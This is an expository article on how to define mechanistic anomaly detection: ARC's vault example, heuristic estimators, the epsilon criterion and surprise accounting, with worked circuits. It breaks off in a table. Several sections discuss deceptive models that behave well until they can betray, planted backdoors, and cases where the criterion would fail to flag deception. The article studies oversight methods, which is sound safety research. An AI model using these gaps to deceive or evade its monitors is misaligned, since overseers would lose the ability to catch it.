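# Formal definitions of "the same internal reason" for a neural network's output

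## The same output produced in different ways

A neural network can produce the same output from two inputs through quite different intermediate calculations. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an input on which a model reaches its output by a different internal process than on trusted data. Trusted data is the set of inputs for which researchers assume the model's outputs arise for acceptable reasons. AI safety researchers took up the problem because a system's outputs may look right to everyone who checks them and still come about in a way that nobody would have approved. To detect such cases, they need to define when two outputs arise for the same reason, which has turned out to be the difficult part.

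The standard example is a diamond in a vault. Paul Christiano described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 Alignment Research Center (ARC) account of his joint work with Mark Xu. ARC works on the theory of AI alignment, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts an image of the diamond sitting undisturbed. The cameras could show this because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will swap it for a fake between two frames of video or tamper with the cameras.

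The same pixels have a different explanation in each case. Ordinarily, the image stays constant because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a theft, the arrangement changes, and the image stays constant only because someone deliberately reproduced it. Christiano proposes finding the explanation that holds on trusted data, calling it the normal reason, and checking whether it still applies to each new input.

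### From the vault to a general problem

In the abstract version, f is a function that returns a number. It combines a model with some property of the model's output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. D is the trusted data, on which f varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x∗, the problem is to say how much of the deviation f(x∗) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation of f on D, and how much comes from new ones.

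Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outliers in how f handles x∗, rather than for unusual inputs. Xu, interviewed by Daniel Filan (2023), compared ordinary anomaly detection to factory quality control, which measures every widget and discards any that lies more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Christiano noted that a model may process an innocuous member of D abnormally, or process a strange input normally. In Xu's example of the second case, a network that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has received before. If it adds them by the same algorithm, its processing is not anomalous.

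His example of the reverse is a system that checks the date before it acts, behaves well before day 50, and does something terrible from then on. Training runs only to day 40. Any explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the claim that the date is always before day 50. That claim is false on day 50, whether or not anyone can recognise the resulting action as harmful. Xu conceded that the same reasoning would flag a harmless system that encounters the year 2024 for the first time.

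Another of his examples has two sensors, a camera and a scale, each of which reports a diamond half the time. In training, both report a diamond half the time, rather than the quarter expected if they were independent, because a real diamond sets off both. Each sensor also misfires occasionally, and very rarely both misfire together. Five levers control the vault, and each pull costs a dollar. The first three together build a wall that stops a robber, the fourth sets off one sensor, and the fifth sets off the other. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will choose levers four and five, which cost two dollars, over the wall, which costs three. So an abnormal way of producing a good-looking output can be rare in training but become common once something selects for that output.

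### No accepted definition

Erik Jenner and his collaborators, who work on the problem experimentally, wrote in 2024 that there was no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. They added that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. In their account, what counts as an anomaly depends on intuitive judgements about examples.

Later work suggests that this is still the case. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) wrote that there is "no principled way" to determine whether an output arose from normal or anomalous mechanisms, and then proposed a practical score. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal research update, a staff member at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the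 topic aside for now, though many colleagues remain optimistic. This may understate ARC's interest. In *returning to arc*, its returning executive director wrote that the main focus for the next six months was finding mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and using them to detect misalignment.

There are, however, several candidates from which one might build a definition:

- Heuristic arguments are formal but revisable estimates that assume quantities are independent unless someone has pointed out a dependence.
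- Surprise accounting scores an explanation by the bits it costs plus the bits of surprise that remain once one has it.
- Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simpler causal model matches a network under corresponding interventions on both.
- Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by resampling every activation (internal value) that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, and measuring whether behaviour survives.
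- Compact proofs establish a bound on a network's performance in fewer steps than checking every input.
- Activation statistics describe the distribution of internal values on trusted data and score how unusual a new input's values are.

### Four questions for each candidate

A usable test needs an anomaly criterion, which is a rule that uses a network and trusted data to classify a new input as normal or abnormal. Four questions help determine how close a candidate comes to supplying this rule.

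*Does it fix a yes or a no without further judgement?* Christiano asks how much of a deviation the usual mechanisms explain, which is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. The method of Keenan and colleagues produces a score and leaves the threshold to the user, who might, for instance, accept false alarms on 5% of trusted data. Deciding which mechanisms are the usual ones can also take judgement, and even a definite criterion can draw the line where its users don't want it. Christiano's diagram shows three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. He expected his approach to separate tampering from the defence, but feared that it would also separate the defence from the case where nobody tries to steal the diamond. After training without any robberies, a new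 and perfectly good defence would then look as suspicious as tampering.

Whether two outputs count as having the same internal reason can depend on how the reasoning is described. Filan objected to Xu that a person who learns chess after other board games is reasoning in the same way as before, if one describes the reasoning coarsely enough, but at that level of coarseness, a system that behaves well until it can seize power has also been doing one thing all along, namely waiting for its chance. Xu called the objection extremely valid. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, raises the same concern about detection in practice. It says that detection requires confidence about what constitutes an individual mechanism, and that current decomposition methods identify which internal features are active, not which mechanisms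 are. If two equally good ways of dividing up the network give opposite verdicts on one input, the verdict depends partly on which division the researcher chose.

A definition that requires more computation than anyone has cannot be used to screen the outputs of a working system, but it may still be useful as a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

One test of a definition is whether it matches the mechanism in cases where the mechanism is known. Researchers can create such cases by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. Keenan and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern. Whoever planted the checkerboard rule knows which inputs trigger it. Christiano recommended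 backdoors for this reason, and also listed less artificial cases. For example, a language model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may say yes because it represents the first as true or because it represents the second as true. Success on planted examples is limited evidence because, as Jenner and his collaborators warned, the cases where researchers know the answer may all be unrepresentative of realistic ones.

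No criterion removes the difficulty with trusted data. Keenan and colleagues point out that their method needs samples where both the outputs and the underlying mechanisms are trusted. Xu's argument for having such a set is that if a million samples contain no catastrophe, the system cannot be causing catastrophes at a rate much above one in a million. This limits how often a bad mechanism has caused a catastrophe, provided someone would have noticed, and it applies to new inputs only if they come from the same distribution.

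### Decidable is not the same as cheap

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct answer for every instance of it. Some well-posed questions are not decidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually halt.

Questions about finite networks are seldom undecidable. A network that takes inputs of n bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a computer with enough time and memory can run it on all of them and record every internal value in a table. If a criterion refers only to that table and compares finitely many candidate explanations, exhaustive search settles the answer. The exceptions are criteria that range over infinitely many possibilities, such as one that asks for the shortest program that produces a given string. Exhaustive search also requires the criterion to define "same mechanism"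 precisely, because otherwise there is nothing specific to search for.

Checking every possible input would take too much computation, even for small images. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three eight-bit colour values per pixel, or 24,576 bits in total, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits.

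In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano uses a test for prime numbers to illustrate how the same output can be produced in different ways. Fermat's test takes a random a smaller than n, computes the remainder of aⁿ on division by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Both results depend on p − 1 dividing n − 1 for every prime factor p of n. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it by coincidence, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

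The two mechanisms produce the same output, and which one is at work is well defined. Factoring n would settle it, but that may take impossibly long when n is large. Faster tests exist, though by Christiano's account nobody knew of one until the 1970s. He had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms for which no efficient test is known. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that there is a true formal statement that distinct mechanisms can always be efficiently distinguished, and that it is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Part of his difficulty was that "distinct mechanisms" has no precise meaning, which makes it harder to search for counterexamples and so to settle whether efficient tests always exist.

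### An example network

In an invented network small enough to check by hand, each input sets three internal bits, a, b and c. On trusted data the bits are independent and equal 1 with probability 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001 respectively. The output is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. No other part of the network uses c. In the vault example, a might stand for the diamond being in place, b for tampering that produces a picture of the diamond, and c for a lamp in the corridor outside.

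| New input | (a, b, c) | Output | Bits that can account for the output | Probability on trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | a | 0.8982 |
| Q | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | b | 0.0001 |
| R | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | a, b | 0.0009 |
| S | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | a | 0.0009 |

The output is 0 only when a and b are both 0, which has probability 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999, so the mean E[f] is 0.9001. All four inputs produce an output of 1, which deviates from the mean by 0.0999, so the output alone does not distinguish them. Only Q gets its output solely from the rare mechanism. P is the common case. S is an unusual input, but the network handles it in the usual way because the calculation does not use the unusual bit.

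The trusted data is not perfectly clean, because b alone switches the output on with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand. About nine in ten samples of a thousand trusted inputs would contain no such case. Christiano allowed for this situation, in which tampering has some small probability on the training distribution even if no example of it appears there.

R is the awkward case because either bit alone would have been enough. Similar cases arise with real language models. In the discussion under the post by Jenner and his collaborators, a reader proposed testing detectors on adversarial prompts, which are strings of text optimised to force a particular answer from a language model. The reply was that when the forced answer is also the correct one, it is hard to know to what extent the anomalous mechanism is present.

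R also shows that the choice of description can matter. One can restate "a or b" as "a, or failing that b" or as "b, or failing that a". The two versions give the same output for all eight possible inputs, and the same account of what produced it on P, Q and S. On R, however, the output comes from a in the first version and from b in the second. A network that adds a and b and caps the sum at 1 gives neither a nor b priority, so its workings provide no basis for choosing between the two versions.

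## Heuristic arguments: which mechanisms account for an output

To check whether the normal reason applies to a new input, Christiano needs an explanation of the network's behaviour on trusted data that can be divided into parts. A proof would be one kind of explanation, but he did not expect anyone to prove from the weights of a model that simulates physics that a diamond in its predictions will usually stay where it is. ARC therefore looked for a looser standard of explanation that would still require showing how the weights produce the behaviour. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) set out the requirements for such a standard and offered a partial version of it.

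### The presumption of independence

Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of a product XY and knows the averages of X and Y, but nothing about how X and Y are related. The presumption of independence is the rule of guessing E[X] × E[Y] and revising the guess if they find a connection.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2 such as 11 and 13, illustrate the rule. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If one treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/ln² N. The estimate is then about N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N and infinitely many overall, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

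The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because one of x and x + 1 is always even. This fact is a further argument that overturns the estimate. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One of them is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.

The probabilities in such an estimate account for chance, but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. For example, if cubes were scattered at random, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ would have a solution in positive whole numbers with probability 1. In fact it has none, because a fixed formula generates every large solution from smaller ones, and there are no small ones to start from.

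Mathematicians often reason this way but have rarely tried to write down the rules. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which continues the project under the name "deductive estimation", cites a 2012 piece by Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier attempt.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that applies the rules, which they call a heuristic estimator. They write it as Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), where X is the quantity to estimate and π₁ to πₙ are the arguments that someone has supplied. The program returns a best guess at X, even when it has no arguments at all. They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

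- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is not negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. ARC later looked for a further condition in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Under the law of iterated expectations for ordinary probabilities, a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning more.

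A program that runs a network on random inputs and averages the results would also count as a heuristic estimator, but it is useless for anomaly detection because it shows that a network usually outputs 1 without showing why. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a deductive estimator, which works forward from the structure of the computation, though they could not define "deductive" formally. Banning randomness would not be enough, since an estimator could use a fixed list of random-looking inputs, which is no more informative than a random list.

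A research update by a staff member at the Alignment Research Center gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its example scores each number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone computes 1,000 of these scores and they add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates the average score as 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores are unrelated and average zero, so each computed score gives information only about its own number. It therefore divides 40 by the full count of 2³⁰ numbers and estimates the average as about 0.00000004.

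### Following averages through a circuit

A chain of additions and multiplications is a convenient stand-in for a network. The following circuit is slightly simpler than the one Christiano and colleagues use. Its inputs, z₁ and z₂, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first gate adds them to give s = z₁ + z₂, and the second multiplies s by z₂ to give y = s × z₂.

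Mean propagation tracks only averages. It adds them at a sum gate and multiplies them at a product gate, so it estimates a mean of 0 + 0 = 0 for s and 0 × 0 = 0 for y. The true mean of y is 1, not 0, because y = z₁z₂ + z₂², where the first term averages 0 and the second averages 1.

Covariance propagation also tracks how the values vary together. The covariance of s and z₂ is the covariance of z₁ and z₂, which is 0, plus the variance of z₂, which is 1. At a product gate, the mean is the product of the two incoming means plus the covariance, or 0 × 0 + 1 = 1. The variance rule treats the incoming values as jointly normal. When both means are 0, it gives the squared covariance plus the product of the two variances, or 1² + 2 × 1 = 3.

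| Quantity | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of s and z₂ | ignored | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of y | ignored | 3 | 3 |

Covariance propagation is exact here because s and z₂ are jointly normal, but adding gates can make it inaccurate. If the circuit then squares z₂ and multiplies the result by y, covariance propagation estimates the new average as 1, but the correct value is 3. The estimate is wrong because it leaves out a three-way relation between s, z₂ and the square of z₂. Cumulant propagation corrects such errors by also tracking cumulants, which measure the part of a relation among several quantities that does not come from relations among fewer of them. Tracking the third-order cumulant of these three values adds the missing 2.

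To save computation, one can track only some covariances and set the rest to zero. An argument is then a list of the pairs to track, and leaving out a pair shows what it contributed. In the two-gate circuit, leaving out the covariance of s and z₂ returns the estimate for y to 0. The average of y is actually 1 because z₂ reaches the multiplication by two routes.

Leaving pairs out can also produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, and that nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to zero gives the square of X − 2Y + Z an average of −1.2, but a square cannot have a negative average. Setting it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could repair this case, but for higher-order relations they had no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Cumulant propagation has all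 the properties they wanted except respect for proofs, which it lacks because it can give squares negative averages. For anomaly detection, this means that it can also attribute less than 0% or more than 100% of a behaviour to a mechanism.

### The epsilon criterion

In the Alignment Research Center post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano proposes a way to turn an explanation into a verdict on a new input. It relies on sub-explanations, each of which selects some of the mechanisms named in a full explanation and leaves out the rest. The procedure has four steps:

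1. Find an explanation π of the behaviour on trusted data, for example of why the model often predicts that the diamond will appear safe.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the probability of tampering and other bad reasons on the trusted data.
3. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it accounts for a share of at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data.
4. On a new input with the same behaviour, find the smallest amount of it that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. If some plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for it, treat the output as abnormal.

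Nobody has to know which mechanisms are bad. If the bad ones together make up no more than ε of the behaviour, the good ones make up at least 1 − ε, so the set of all good mechanisms is among the plausibly good ones. An output that arises only from bad mechanisms will therefore always raise an alarm. (In one reply to a commenter, Christiano states the last step the other way round, but the post and his other replies agree with the version given here.)

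His simplest case has N disjoint reasons (no two operate together) with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set of reasons is plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N), so one can leave out a single reason exactly when its share of the total is at most ε. Here the criterion amounts to flagging every output whose reason is rare on trusted data.

### Verdicts on the example network

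In the example network from the previous section, two mechanisms, a and b, can make the output 1. On trusted data, a is 1 with probability 0.9 and the output is 1 with probability 0.9001, so a alone accounts for 0.9/0.9001, or 99.989%, of the behaviour. The bit b alone accounts for 0.001/0.9001, or about 0.11%.

With ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation must account for at least 99.9%. The sub-explanation that includes only a meets this threshold, but it accounts for nothing on Q, where a is 0 and b is 1, so the criterion flags Q. With ε = 0.0001, the threshold is 99.99%, and a alone falls just short. Only the full explanation qualifies, and Q passes because that explanation includes b. P, R and S pass at both settings because a is 1 in all three.

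The verdict on Q changes at ε = 0.0001/0.9001, about 0.000111. This is slightly above 0.0001, the probability that b switches the output on by itself, because step 3 measures shares of the behaviour and the output is 1 on only 90% of trusted data. Setting ε to exactly 0.0001 would therefore let Q through.

These two reasons overlap slightly, unlike those in Christiano's simple case. Both bits are 1 in about nine cases in ten thousand, and the calculation above counts those cases toward both reasons. The two restatements from the previous section, "a, or failing that b" and "b, or failing that a", make the reasons disjoint. Under the second, cases where both bits are 1 count only toward b, so a's share falls to 0.8991/0.9001, or 99.889%.

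| Reading of the network | Flagged at ε = 0.0001 | Flagged at ε = 0.001 | Flagged at ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b overlap | none | Q | Q |
| a, or failing that b | none | Q | Q |
| b, or failing that a | none | none | Q and R |

The rule is definite, but its verdicts depend on which of the three readings of the same network we use. At ε = 0.001 the verdicts differ on Q, the clearest case of tampering. A larger ε removes that difference but creates one on R, where the diamond is in place and somebody also tampers. The criterion gives a definite answer only after someone has fixed both ε and the division into mechanisms.

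### What a sub-explanation may leave out

Even with the mechanisms fixed, the criterion needs limits on how a sub-explanation can select from them. If sub-explanations could make exceptions for individual inputs, one for the example network could be "a or b, except on input S". S makes up slightly less than 0.1% of the behaviour, so this sub-explanation accounts for just over 99.9% of it and is plausibly good at ε = 0.001. It doesn't account for S, so the criterion would flag S. The criterion would likewise flag R and any other input whose share of the behaviour is below ε, which is nearly every input in a network with many possible inputs.

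Christiano wants choosing sub-explanations to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label cases good or bad at will. He says in the comments that ARC had some ways of defining which selections are permitted, but he does not commit to one in the post. A natural remedy is to penalise an explanation for every exception, for instance by a number of bits.

Step 4 also searches for the selection that gives the lowest figure, and even valid arguments can mislead when someone picks them for their effect. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1. The default estimate of the sum is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and a correct proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which numbers to reveal can do this reliably. Christiano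 and colleagues thought the problem was probably confined to badly behaved quantities, such as certain infinite sums, and wrote that if it affected ordinary ones, the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in question.

The criterion must also work on single inputs, whereas heuristic arguments estimate averages. In the two-gate circuit, the covariance of s and z₂ explains why y averages 1, but a single input has no covariance. One could instead expand y into z₁z₂ + z₂². If z₁ is 2 and z₂ is −1, the terms are −2 and 1, and y is −1. Then z₂², which explains the whole average, accounts for −100% of this output, and z₁z₂ accounts for 200%. It is unclear what "the smallest amount accounted for" should mean when contributions have opposite signs.

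In its post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes this gap as the lack of a nonlinear form of attribution, which would measure how well part of an explanation captures one concrete instance. In 2022, ARC was trying to solve this problem for backdoor detection in models where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance.

### Rare reasons and new solutions

Since the criterion flags rare reasons, it raises false alarms when a normal behaviour has many small causes. Christiano imagines that a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond's image stable, and that ε is one in a billion. A sub-explanation can leave out any one kind and still be plausibly good, so the criterion flags an input that depends on the omitted kind, just as it would flag tampering. He considers such errors mild and suggests using a smaller ε or asking the AI for plans that rely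 on each reason about as often as it occurs in the trusted data.

A smaller ε helps only if it is still above the combined share of bad reasons in the trusted data and below the share of each normal reason that should pass. If tampering is more common in that data than some legitimate reason is, no value of ε separates them. Careful data preparation can reduce the share of bad reasons, but it doesn't make the legitimate ones more common.

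Christiano took more seriously the problem that a new but perfectly good defence can look like tampering. Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center post, argued that such solutions would be the typical important case. If no drug had ever cured a certain cancer, for example, nobody could require a new drug to cure it for the normal reason. Christiano replied that one wants the patient to *appear on camera* for the normal reason, not to *be healthy* for the normal reason.

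With a single sensor, he sees no way to enforce this distinction, because requiring the camera to show a diamond for the usual reason does not specify which stage of the causal chain must stay as usual. He proposes adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. A diamond that is really there affects both the camera and the plate, whereas a robber has to tamper with each separately. The most recent common cause of the two readings is therefore the diamond being safe.

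The behaviour to explain is now the agreement between the sensors. As before, a sub-explanation must account for at least 1 − ε of this behaviour on trusted data. It must also account separately for each sensor's reading on the new input. The goal is to find the sub-explanation that meets both conditions and accounts for the least agreement on the new input.

If a robber tampers with both sensors, a sub-explanation can include how tampering affects the camera and the plate individually, but omit the fact that it makes their readings agree. This sub-explanation accounts for trusted data almost as well as the full explanation, because there the real diamond produces the agreement. On the new input, it accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the criterion raises an alarm.

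A clever defence leaves no such gap. To account for the readings on the new input, a sub-explanation must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. To account for the trusted data, it must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement. Together these links explain the agreement on the new input, so the defence passes.

The repair seems to require trusted data in which the diamond is sometimes missing, since two readings that never change have no covariance to explain. Christiano thought the repair was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, such as cumulant propagation, but ARC had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations and attribution would work. He also argued that the original criterion would be useful without the repair. If the worry is a model that deceives its overseers, flagging every unfamiliar situation for closer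 human review may be enough.

### When one explanation covers good and bad cases

The method can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Ramana Kumar pointed out that an explanation in terms of weights and circuits need not correspond to anything people mean by a safe diamond. A circuit might behave like object permanence on the trusted data without being about objects. If it kept working the same way after a theft, the explanation would still apply even though the diamond was gone.

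Christiano replied that an explanation may cover both good and bad cases, as long as another plausibly good explanation covers the trusted data but not the theft. The criterion takes the minimum over all plausibly good sub-explanations, so it fails only if every one of them covers the theft. He doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example, starting with what the robber does to make the diamond look undisturbed.

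Such a failure occurs if the example network receives its input with a and b already merged into one bit, which is 1 if either of them is. Every sub-explanation that covers P then also covers Q, so the criterion can't flag Q. This may not count against the definition, because nothing inside the network separates the two cases and there may be no internal fact for a detector to find.

Kumar then objected that this makes the approach impossible to refute. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and he thought these conditions were contradictory. Christiano disagreed. He said researchers could look for models that intuitively do know the difference, even though no heuristic argument separates the two mechanisms. More directly, they could look for a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complicated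 plan to tamper with the sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the normal reason. If ARC ever had a working method, researchers could also try it on planted backdoors. He acknowledged that all of this is hard to do before anyone has defined "heuristic argument" precisely.

Vikrant Varma raised the case of a deceptive model whose outputs might always come from a single goal. Such a model gives honest answers in training because honesty serves the goal, and lies later for the same reason. Deceptive reasoning would then be part of the explanation of its good behaviour. Christiano proposed treating the choice between honesty and betrayal as a step within the model. On trusted data, this step always chooses honesty, so a sub-explanation can replace it with that constant and still account for the behaviour. When the model chooses to lie, the constant is wrong and the sub-explanation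 fails, so the method flags the output.

The reply works if the model contains a step whose result we can hold fixed. But a model might instead calculate which answer to each question best serves its goal, without representing honesty as an option. In training, the best answer would always be the true one, but there would be no separate decision to replace with a constant. Replacing the entire calculation with "give the true answer" would describe what the model does without identifying any of its mechanisms. Christiano rules out this kind of shortcut in his reply to Kumar, where he says that a heuristic argument has to trace which activations are correlated and why, and cannot simply assert that a predictor works.

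### Searching for the explanation

The epsilon criterion is decidable, given a finite list of mechanisms and an exact rule for computing the share that each selection accounts for. A program can check all 2ⁿ selections from a list of n mechanisms, although this would take far too much computation for a long list. The criterion does not include a method for producing the list.

Charlie Steiner asked Christiano whether the method would need a second AI to judge the first, and a third to judge the second. Christiano said it would not, because finding the explanation and finding the sub-explanation are both problems in NP, which means one can check a proposed answer quickly even if finding it is hard. An untrusted system could do the search, and a simple program could check the result. This requires an estimator that runs quickly and that people have reason to trust.

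Finding explanations may still be the hardest part. In the same comments, Christiano considered a deliberately scrambled program that outputs 1 if either condition A or condition B is true. An efficient test can still tell the two mechanisms apart by unscrambling the program and inspecting it, but discovering that test from the scrambled program alone may be very difficult.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) staff member describes the general form of this obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic resources could learn more from its code than from running it. If training produced networks like that, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

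A former ARC researcher examined the difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a series of critical posts. The instalment on finding explanations, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, also gives an intuition for why the search for them could succeed. Training a large language model leads it to memorise some facts separately and compress others into a theory. Before any such model had been trained, one could have objected that it would never have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and that nothing would tell it when to compress these facts. A search over heuristic arguments might likewise learn which regularities to explain together, given the right measure of success. The analogy gives some reason to expect that such a measure exists, but doesn't show what it is.

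### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research to using heuristic arguments for anomaly detection. In ARC's more recent update, anomaly detection is the last of five ingredients in its plan and the only optional one. The plan is now to estimate, from a model's internal structure, how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. The staff member thinks that if anyone could make the idea of anomaly detection precise, a working version would solve both deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by unintended means.

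Most of the recent progress has been on the estimator. A talk called *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. The team then turned to theory on simpler networks with random weights, which led to a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, for anything that random sampling can estimate, some mechanistic method does at least as well with the same compute, on average over random networks of a given architecture. ARC also reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling on problems involving the average of random products.

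The most developed result is in the staff member's update. ARC has an algorithm that takes the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a basic network made of successive layers, and estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The algorithm carries cumulants from layer to layer, as in the circuit above, and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. The accuracy holds on average over random choices of the weights.

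This is progress on the problem that Christiano, Neyman and Xu posed, but it does not yet meet the epsilon criterion. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no normal reason to compare with an abnormal one. In a trained network, the interesting mechanisms are the ones that make it differ from a random network, and someone has to identify them for the estimator. The staff member writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The estimates are also of averages over a known distribution of inputs, whereas an anomaly detector has to judge one input at a time.

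In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director describes its research as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations would let ARC define training objectives in terms of what causes a behaviour, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

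## Surprise accounting: choosing among explanations by counting bits

The epsilon criterion flags almost everything if a sub-explanation can make exceptions for individual inputs without penalty. Surprise accounting penalizes exceptions in bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, proposes surprise accounting as a measure of how much understanding a heuristic explanation contains.

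In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. Surprise accounting adds two amounts:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of coincidences or free choices it contains. The surprise of the behaviour is how unlikely the behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of these two surprises is lower.

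For the example network, the explanation "a or b, except on input S" needs 3 bits to specify which of the eight inputs is S. It also predicts the output on S less well than plain "a or b" does. Its total number of bits is higher, so a search for the lowest total would reject it.

The total also helps decide what counts as an explanation, such as whether a lookup table explains the answers of a network that has memorised a set of facts. ARC considers the table good enough unless an explanation based on how the network generalises has a lower total.

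### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Every input feeds into two trees, each of which uses seven AND and OR gates to produce one value. A final OR gate combines the two values, and some of the wires have NOT gates on them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on every input.

Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible settings. Without any explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each carries 1 bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits.

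The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. If AND and OR were equally likely, this takes 1 bit to specify. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise. The total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the leftmost layer, exactly one of the two always has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. The paired values therefore start with a correlation of −1. At each later layer, the correlation stays the same if the paired gates differ and becomes zero if they are the same. If nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gates, the correlation halves on average at each of these layers, reaching −0.125 at the final OR. This raises the probability of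 TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. There are 15 pairs of inputs, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits. The total is then about 107.17 bits, less than a tenth of a bit lower than without the pattern.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and negating the inputs negates the output. For example, "not (x and y)" is the same as "(not x) or (not y)". The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. The seven pairs of gates add 7 more bits, and no surprise remains.

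| Explanation | Cost in bits | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
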